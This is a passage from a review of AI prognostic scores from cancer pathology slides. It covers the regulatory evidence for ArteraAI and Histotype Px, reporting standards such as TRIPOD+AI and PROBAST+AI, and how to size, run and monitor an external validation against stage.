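| DIRECT-AI, US | Registry | Men who receive the test in routine care | Changes in treatment, doctors' confidence and long-term outcomes | First patient announced August 2026 |

PROSTATE-IQ is the only randomised trial of the four. Its registered title mentions personalised treatment and quality of life, not survival (Urology Times, 2025). If the trial succeeds, it could spare men some side effects of hormone therapy. But unless one arm is treated without the score, the trial can only show which drug treatment works better in men with a given score, not whether men benefit from having the test.

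The Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR) lists ASTuTE as open and non-randomised. According to Cancer Council Victoria's *ASTuTE*, the trial aims to find out whether the test helps doctors make more informed recommendations. Changes in recommendations are fairly easy to count, but whether they are improvements will depend on outcomes, which usually take many years to appear in intermediate-risk prostate cancer.

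VANGUARD PATH has a £1,872,042 grant, according to Prostate Cancer UK's *Using AI to improve the way we diagnose and treat prostate cancer*. The researchers will first score biopsies from men with at least five years of follow-up and compare the predictions with what happened, The Independent reports. They will then use the software on new biopsies in clinics, focusing on cases where doctors find it hard to choose a treatment. Prostate Cancer UK (2025) names hospitals in Oxford, Bristol and Glasgow as the sites. This order is sensible because the first stage can reveal poor calibration in British patients before anyone acts on a score. However, five years of follow-up is short for prostate cancer, and the software predicts ten-year risks.

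DIRECT-AI is an observational registry that includes only men whose doctors have already ordered the test (Imaging Technology News, 2026). These doctors are probably more willing than others to act on the result, so the registry may overestimate how often the score would change treatment elsewhere. Doctors' confidence is also a weak endpoint, because a wrong score can raise it as easily as a right one.

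For bowel cancer, an intervention study of CAPAI was still in preparation when Bakker's group presented its Dutch results in October 2025.

### What the FDA accepted for prostate cancer

The FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The agency also created a category for software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis, so later products can use ArteraAI Prostate as a reference.

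The authorised software calculates its score from the slide alone. Users can enter clinical data, but these appear only in the printed report. The multimodal model that Esteva's group built is a different system, although the names are easy to confuse. The commercial ArteraAI Prostate Test combines the slide with clinical information, so its results in trial tissue don't directly show how well the authorised software works.

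The FDA's evidence for the authorised version came from 886 patients at three American sites. The ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk group, 3.3% in the low-risk group and 8.1% overall. The agency argues that the software is beneficial because the risks in the high- and low-risk groups differed significantly from the overall risk. This shows that the score is prognostic, but not that it outperforms or adds to existing tools, since Gleason grade or PSA would probably pass the same test.

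Only 72 of the patients were African American. Among those in the low-risk group, the ten-year risk was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other low-risk patients. It was also higher than the average for the whole cohort. This difference may be due to chance because there were so few patients, but a doctor who tells such a patient that his risk is about 3% could be greatly understating it. The FDA advises taking the small number of patients into account when using these estimates.

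The authorisation covers men aged 55 or over without metastases who are candidates for treatment intended to cure, including active surveillance. Doctors must use the score along with other clinicopathological factors and a complete standard evaluation. For this category, the agency requires data on reproducibility and a clinical validation set that is independent of the development data and represents the intended patients. It doesn't require a prospective trial or a comparison with stage.

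### The breast score and its cut-off

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The 510(k) route requires a company to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, in this case ArteraAI Prostate. The software combines slides with age, tumour size and nodal status, and is for patients with hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative early breast cancer and at most limited nodal disease.

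FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a retrospective study of 1,271 patients at three American sites, with 81% from one of them.

| Risk group | Patients | Metastasis within 5 years | Metastasis within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 827 | 0.9% (0.4 to 1.8) | 2.8% (1.6 to 4.7) |
| High | 444 | 8.7% (6.4 to 11.8) | 16.6% (12.8 to 21.5) |

The high-risk group included 38 of the 45 patients who developed metastases within five years. If censoring is ignored, the split into two groups gives a five-year AUC of about 0.76. But T and N mostly record tumour size and nodal status, so some of this separation comes from stage. The clinical results don't compare the score with a model that uses only age, tumour size and nodal status, so they don't show what the slides add.

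Artera chose the cut-off to give each group enough patients for later validation and to keep the groups clinically interpretable. It didn't derive the cut-off from the risk at which chemotherapy becomes worthwhile, so "high risk" doesn't mean that a patient should have chemotherapy.

The FDA also reviewed how stable the categories were. Three laboratories scanned 50 tumours five times each on two makes of scanner. On the Philips scanner, three tumours changed category between scans. One was low-risk in every scan at one laboratory and high-risk in every scan at another. For three tumours, the most common category on the Leica scanner differed from that on the Philips scanner. The company deliberately included borderline cases, so changes of category may be less common in ordinary practice.

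A change of category matters because the report gives patients the metastasis rate observed in their score range. Five-year risk was 1.4% for scores from 25 to 30 and 6.6% for scores from just above 30 to 50. A tumour with a score close to 30 could therefore get either figure, depending on the laboratory. A smooth curve of risk against score would avoid this jump.

Both authorisations include a plan that lets Artera add scanners after validating them. This validation should count the patients who change category as well as checking the C-index, as the two-scanner test of DoMore-v1-CRC showed.

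In October 2026 the FDA cleared TumorSight Risk, a breast cancer recurrence score that uses MRI with pathology and clinical data but doesn't analyse slides (OncLive, *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool*, 2026).

### The CE mark for Histotype Px Colorectal

A CE mark allows a company to sell a product in the European Union. Histotype Px Colorectal, the commercial version of the Oslo score, received one in May 2022, according to 360Dx's *DoMore Diagnostics Obtains CE Mark for AI Algorithm* (2022). Proscia, a software company that works with DoMore, notes that the mark falls under the old European directive for laboratory tests and that the product is for research use only outside the EU. Manufacturers could certify most tests themselves under that directive, whereas the regulation that replaced it requires an outside body to review far more of them.

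The evidence behind a European CE mark is harder to examine than the evidence behind an FDA decision. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, found four FDA-authorised AI products for slides and at least nine with a CE mark by February 2026, but had to find the European ones through web searches and references in articles. When DoMore Diagnostics announced its CE mark, it cited the Lancet study by Skrede's group, which tested an early version of the algorithm. The company had since improved the software, so that study's QUASAR 2 results don't necessarily apply to the version on sale.

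Sectra's *Histotype Px® Colorectal* describes a risk profile for patients with completely removed stage II or III cancer, which doctors combine with T and N categories and the number of lymph nodes examined. The intended use does not include superiority over stage.

DoMore makes a stronger claim in its marketing. In *Personalising cancer treatment with AI and digital pathology*, its chief executive, Furuseth, writes that AI markers can "significantly enhance and outperform existing staging methods". The European Society for Medical Oncology hosts the article but states that it doesn't endorse the content. Furuseth cites the 2022 paper on CAPAI, which already includes T and N categories. The study can therefore support the claim that stage plus a slide score beats a guideline-based grouping, but not that the slide score alone beats stage.

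*Precision biomarker based on digital pathology and artificial intelligence*, a CORDIS report on an EU-funded project to develop the biomarker, acknowledges that the biomarker needs more validation before guidelines and insurers will accept it. The report also notes that withholding chemotherapy requires much more evidence than adding a treatment.

A score that is only prognostic would perform well in both treated and untreated patients. Good performance in both groups is therefore not a sign that the score may predict benefit from chemotherapy, although the same report presents it as one.

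### Prostate cancer guidelines

The NCCN publishes widely used treatment guidelines as well as its risk groups. Furuseth reports that the NCCN's prostate guidelines were the first to include an AI test of this kind. Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026) describes the ArteraAI Prostate Test as recommended by guidelines.

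The published evidence for this test comes mainly from stored tissue from randomised trials, including the internal comparison in which it outperformed the NCCN's own risk groups. A guideline listing makes doctors more likely to order a test, but it isn't evidence that testing improves survival.

Wider use may also make that evidence harder to collect, because researchers may find it difficult to recruit patients for a trial in which half of them go without a score that many doctors already rely on. CorePlus, a laboratory in Puerto Rico, began using the test routinely in July 2026, a month before Artera announced the first patient in DIRECT-AI.

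## Reporting standards and the steps of a sound external validation

Doctors, regulators and guideline committees mostly judge a slide score from published studies. Systematic reviews show that few of these studies include an external validation, and that many of those validations omit calibration. Medical organisations and research groups have published standards for such studies, but a study can meet a reporting standard and still test a score poorly.

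### What systematic reviews found

Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, reviewed 48 studies that combined slides with molecular data, such as gene activity, to predict overall survival. Whittle, Legha and colleagues, in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, reviewed 287 studies from June and July 2023 of cancer prediction models of any kind.

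| | Slides with molecular data | All cancer prediction models |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with external validation | 5 of 48 (10%) | 89 of 287 (31%) |
| Assessed calibration | 4 of 48 (8%) | 57 of those 89 (64%) |
| Assessed clinical utility | 7 of 48 (15%) | 33 of those 89 (37%) |
| Justified the sample size | 0 of 48 | 1 of those 89 |

Below the first row, the right-hand column covers only the 89 studies with external validation, so its figures should be better. Of these studies, 78 tested a model developed in the same paper. Only three of the 287 studies tested an existing model without developing a new one. In 31 of the 89, patients were clustered, for example by hospital, but no study examined whether performance differed between clusters. Average results could therefore have hidden a failure at one hospital, like that of Grisi's Prost40M model in Brazil.

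All 48 studies in Jennings's review used TCGA, and 18 of them did not describe their patients. C-indices ranged from 0.550 to 0.857 overall and from 0.583 to 0.778 in the five external validations. The MultiSurv model had a C-index of 0.809 with clinical data alone, 0.787 with slides and molecular data, and 0.569 with slides alone. A paper that compared only the last two results would have reported a large gain from adding molecular data, even though the model did better with clinical data alone.

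Jennings's group also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in the study distort the reported performance. The group judged 45 of the 48 evaluations to be at high risk and three to be unclear. The worst of four areas determines the overall rating, and the group rated the statistical analysis of all 45 as high risk, for reasons such as missing calibration and unexplained sample sizes. A high rating does not show that a model fails, but a reader cannot tell from such a paper how much of the reported performance is real.

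Reviews of single cancers found similar problems. Breen, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in ovarian cancer histopathology*, rated all 45 studies they found at high or unclear risk of bias. For prostate cancer, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* covers 43 studies, fewer than half of which reported calibration or decision curves. The researchers conclude that AI consistently outperforms the NCCN approach. However, they searched only journals in the top two quartiles of a ranking, and they warn that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. Many of the models used MRI, PET scans or PSA instead of slides, so the conclusion is weak evidence about slide scores.

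### What the main standards require

REMARK is a 20-item checklist for studies of tumour markers, published by Lisa McShane, Douglas Altman and colleagues in 2005. It is the oldest of the five main standards. Under REMARK, researchers should explain how they chose cut-offs and the sample size, and report the marker's effect in a model with the standard prognostic variables, whether or not those variables are significant. Skrede's group should therefore also have reported an adjusted model for QUASAR 2 that included grade.

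In 2016, Michael Kattan and colleagues published the AJCC's criteria for endorsing a risk calculator. The calculator must predict death, from any cause or from the cancer, so a score that predicts only relapse or metastasis does not qualify. Researchers must also report discrimination and calibration, describe the patients' initial treatment and use patients who resemble those treated today. The AJCC rejects a model if the validation included few events, if many patients had essentially no follow-up, or if the amount of missing data is unknown. Other people must be able to calculate the prediction from published details or through free access to the model, which would exclude a commercial slide score with secret weights and a fee for every test.

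*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for reporting any prediction model and replaces a 2015 checklist. For an external validation, researchers should justify the sample size, state how they calculated the predictions, compare the new patients with the development patients and report any recalibration. They should also say where to find the protocol and the registration, or state that they had neither. Collins's group points out that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

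*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides that tool. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four areas: patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers judge, for example, whether the included patients are representative, whether training data leaked into the test, and whether the analysis handled censored patients properly. SurvFinder's exclusion of relapse-free patients with less than 24 months of follow-up would count against it on two of these questions.

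Reviewers using PROBAST+AI rate applicability separately from bias. For example, a well-conducted analysis of the QUASAR 2 trial could have a low risk of bias but still apply poorly to patients considering going without chemotherapy, because everyone in the trial received it.

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its requirements, known as EBAI, online in November 2025. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology* (Aldea, 2026) describes how 37 experts agreed on them over four rounds. The requirements divide AI biomarkers into classes. ILCN, a lung cancer news outlet, reports that Aldea told a 2026 congress that each class has its own minimum requirements. Class A is for software that measures an established biomarker, and class B is for software that estimates a known biomarker indirectly. Shamai's breast model, which estimates the Oncotype DX score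 from slides, fits class B. A survival score that does not stand in for any existing test belongs in the third class, for new biomarkers.

For every class, ESMO expects several measures of performance and calibration, and a primary objective defined in advance. Developers must show that the biomarker works in every intended setting, including on different equipment and in different patient groups. Doctors should not use it for another type of cancer without supporting evidence. Testing only on slides scanned by a single laboratory would not be enough to validate a product that hospitals will run on their own scanners.

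### When prospective evidence is needed

REMARK, the AJCC criteria, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI all allow studies of stored slides, because these standards mainly concern whether a model predicts outcomes. The ranking by Simon, Paik and Hayes also allows such studies if the tissue comes from suitable trials.

Validating a score on stored slides is not enough to show that using it improves care. *Beyond XAI* (2026) notes that established biomarker frameworks separate clinical validity, the link between a test result and the outcome, from clinical utility, whether the test helps patients. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends using slide scores only to support risk assessment until prospective studies have tested their utility. Researchers running such studies can use other checklists: DECIDE-AI for early clinical use, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols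 and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

### Freezing the model and registering the analysis

A sound external validation starts with freezing everything that can change a patient's score. This includes the network's weights, the feature extractor, the software that finds the tissue, the image resolution, and the rules for patients with several slides or an unreadable one. Researchers also need to fix the cut-offs, and the coefficients and baseline survival of any model that combines the score with stage. They can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the software files, so that anyone can confirm the files are unchanged. The results apply only to that version, so an updated one, such as DoMore's current software, needs its own test.

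Some models need a local adjustment before use, as Shamai's breast score did. The model still counts as frozen if the researchers write down the adjustment procedure in advance and exclude the patients used for it from the test.

Next, the researchers publicly register the analysis plan before anyone links a score to an outcome. The plan should name one primary endpoint, one time horizon, the comparator, the treatment thresholds and the subgroups, and say how the researchers will handle censoring and missing data. Registration makes it harder to quietly drop a cohort with a disappointing result. Only 2.2% of the validation studies in Whittle's review were registered, and 1.1% had an accessible protocol.

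### Choosing the patients

The cohort should match a written statement of who will use the score and for which decision. If doctors will use it to choose chemotherapy after surgery for stage II and III colon cancer, the researchers should include consecutive patients who faced that choice. They should exclude patients only for reasons a doctor could have known at the time. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide to prediction models in oncology, ranks validation on patients from different centres above validation on later patients from the same centre, but describes both as useful. If hospitals will prepare and scan their own slides when they use the score, they should also do so in the study.

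TCGA is convenient and can serve as an additional test, but it is rarely a good main cohort for external validation, because its hospitals were not chosen to represent the patients a score is intended for.

### Calculating the sample size

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. Suppose researchers expect a five-year AUC of 0.68 for a finely coded staging model and 0.73 for the slide score, and 20% of patients relapse within five years. They want an 80% chance of detecting this 0.05 difference at the 5% significance level.

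1. The standard error of the difference must be at most 0.05/2.8, or 0.0179. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.
2. With four non-events for every event, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.318/√n for staging and 0.306/√n for the score, where n is the number of events.
3. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5 because they come from the same patients, the standard error of the difference is 0.312/√n.
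4. Setting 0.312/√n equal to 0.0179 gives n = 306 events, or 1,530 patients whose five-year status is known.
5. If 20% of patients leave the study early, the researchers need about 1,910 patients with scores. If one in five patients has no usable slide, they have to start with about 2,400.

The formula does not account for the extra uncertainty from censoring weights, so a simulation based on the expected follow-up would be a useful check. The required number depends heavily on the size of the lead and also on the correlation, which will be lower if the score and stage measure different things.

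| True lead over staging | Events needed, correlation 0.5 | Events needed, correlation 0.3 | Patients with known status, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 73 | 101 | 365 |
| 0.05 | 306 | 429 | 1,530 |
| 0.02 | 1,960 | 2,750 | 9,800 |

Many published cohorts are too small to compare a risk score with stage. In the TCGA cohort that the Beijing team used, 86 patients died of their cancer, which would be enough to detect only a lead of about 0.10 or more. A non-significant difference in such a cohort is therefore weak evidence that the score and stage are equally good.

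Showing that a score adds to stage usually takes fewer events. For a score with an adjusted hazard ratio of HR per standard deviation, the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately:

events = 7.85 / [(ln HR)² × (1 − R²)]

Here 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding, and R² is the share of the score's variation that the other variables explain. In Reitsam's study of the DACHS score, fat contact, T category and nodal status explained about 30%. At that R² and a hazard ratio of 1.3, researchers need 163 events. But a significant hazard ratio of this size may come with a tiny gain in C-index, as it did in Cologne, so a study designed only to detect the hazard ratio may be too small to measure the gain.

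The cohort also has to be large enough to check calibration. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted events is about √((1 − p)/n), where p is the event rate and n is the number of observed events. With 306 events and a rate of 20%, it is 0.051, so the 95% interval extends about 10% either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to reveal serious miscalibration, such as predicting twice as many relapses as occur.

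### The comparison with stage

The comparator should be the best staging model that doctors could use with the information they already have. Researchers should fit it in the development patients, with separate T and N categories, and fit a clinicopathological version that adds grade and other routine factors. If hospitals used different staging editions, researchers should restage all patients under the same one. In the same patients, they should compare the slide score with the staging model, and the clinicopathological model with and without the score. They should report the two results separately.

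The people who run the software should not know the patients' outcomes. They should also record how many slides fail at each hospital.

For each comparison, the researchers report the paired difference in AUC or C-index with its confidence interval, then each model's calibration and its net benefit at the registered thresholds. They should decide beforehand how large a lead would matter. In the example, an observed lead of 0.05 would have an interval of about 0.015 to 0.085, which is statistically significant. But if the plan required a lead of at least 0.03 to justify the cost of scanning, the study would not have shown that the score meets that requirement, because the interval extends below 0.03. Showing that it does would take a larger cohort.

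### Checking hospitals and subgroups

The researchers should report how much the risk score outperforms staging at each hospital as well as overall. If 1,530 patients were spread evenly over ten hospitals, each hospital would have about 31 events, and the margin of error around its difference would be about ±0.11. That is precise enough to detect a complete failure of the score at one hospital, but not a moderate one.

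A random-effects meta-analysis can combine the hospitals' results while estimating how much the true lead varies between hospitals. Suppose the average lead is 0.04 and the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.03. If the leads follow a bell curve, 95% of hospitals have a true lead between −0.02 and 0.10, and staging outperforms the score in about one hospital in eleven. For a hospital considering buying the software, this range is more useful than the average lead. In practice the range would be wider, because researchers estimate both the average and the standard deviation from a limited set of hospitals.

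Each subgroup needs enough patients for a useful estimate of risk. If the true risk is 9%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 126 patients with complete follow-up. The FDA's evidence for ArteraAI Prostate included only 72 African American patients. The registered plan should therefore set a minimum number of patients for each important subgroup, even if this means recruiting more patients from some hospitals.

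### Giving the test to an outside team

In the last step, a team with no stake in the score carries out the validation. The developers supply the frozen software and help with technical problems before the analysis begins. Another group holds the outcomes, as the organisers did in Spaans's competition. The outside team has the right to publish the results whatever they are. Hospitals can run the software on their own computers, so they don't have to send patients' slides to the company.

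Independent testing may be difficult when a company controls access to its model. A regulator or insurer has more power than a research group to require such testing. Even an independent team can choose an easy cohort or a weak comparator, so it still needs to register its plan.

### Why no model is validated for good

Ben Van Calster and colleagues argued in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that even a successful external validation does not settle whether a model works, because patients differ between places, hospitals measure predictors differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. Performance should therefore vary, and one validation shows how the model did in particular patients at a particular time. Collins's group repeats the point in TRIPOD+AI and prefers to speak of "evaluating" a model.

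All three reasons apply to slide scores. An older population changes the case mix, a new scanner changes the images, and better chemotherapy changes how many patients relapse. The second reason is particularly strong because Howard's and Thiringer's experiments showed that networks can be very sensitive to differences between hospitals and scanners.

Deep-learning risk scores need stricter local checks than TNM stage, which doctors use everywhere without local testing. A pathologist who counts four affected nodes will assign the same N category whatever scanner is used, and doctors can see what the category means, but a network's score can shift without anyone noticing. Stage also loses accuracy in some settings, and treatment has changed the survival associated with each category, so researchers should update the survival figures for stage too.

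Van Calster and his co-authors recommended more and better validation studies of promising models, regular monitoring, and updating when performance changes. A hospital that uses a slide score could start monitoring it with checks that don't require survival data. Its laboratory can keep a fixed set of slides and rescan them after every change of scanner or software. Any shift in their scores must then have a technical cause.

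The hospital can also monitor the share of patients classed as high-risk. In QUASAR 2, DoMore-v1-CRC classed 24% of patients as "poor" on one scanner. A hospital that expects the same share should see about 48 high-risk patients in its next 200, and chance alone would rarely take the number outside 36 to 60. If it finds 70 (35%), which matches the share on the other scanner, it should rescan some of the slides on the old machine before acting on the scores. The rescans would help show whether the scanner or a change in the patients caused the increase.

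Checking calibration takes longer, because the hospital has to wait for relapses. With 20 events and an event rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model could show an observed-to-predicted ratio anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.48. A hospital that recalibrated every year on so few events would mostly be adjusting the model to random variation. With 100 events, the range narrows to 0.84 to 1.19. Hospitals that share a laboratory can pool their patients to reach 100 events sooner, and relapses within two years can give a warning before five-year results are available.

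Recalibration can also go wrong if doctors act on the score. Suppose a model correctly predicts that high-risk patients have a 40% risk of relapse without chemotherapy, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 35%. If treatment lowers the risk to 30%, the model appears to overestimate it. A hospital that recalibrated the model to 30% would stop recommending chemotherapy to these patients, and their risk would return to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate the risk with and without it, ideally using the effect measured in randomised trials.
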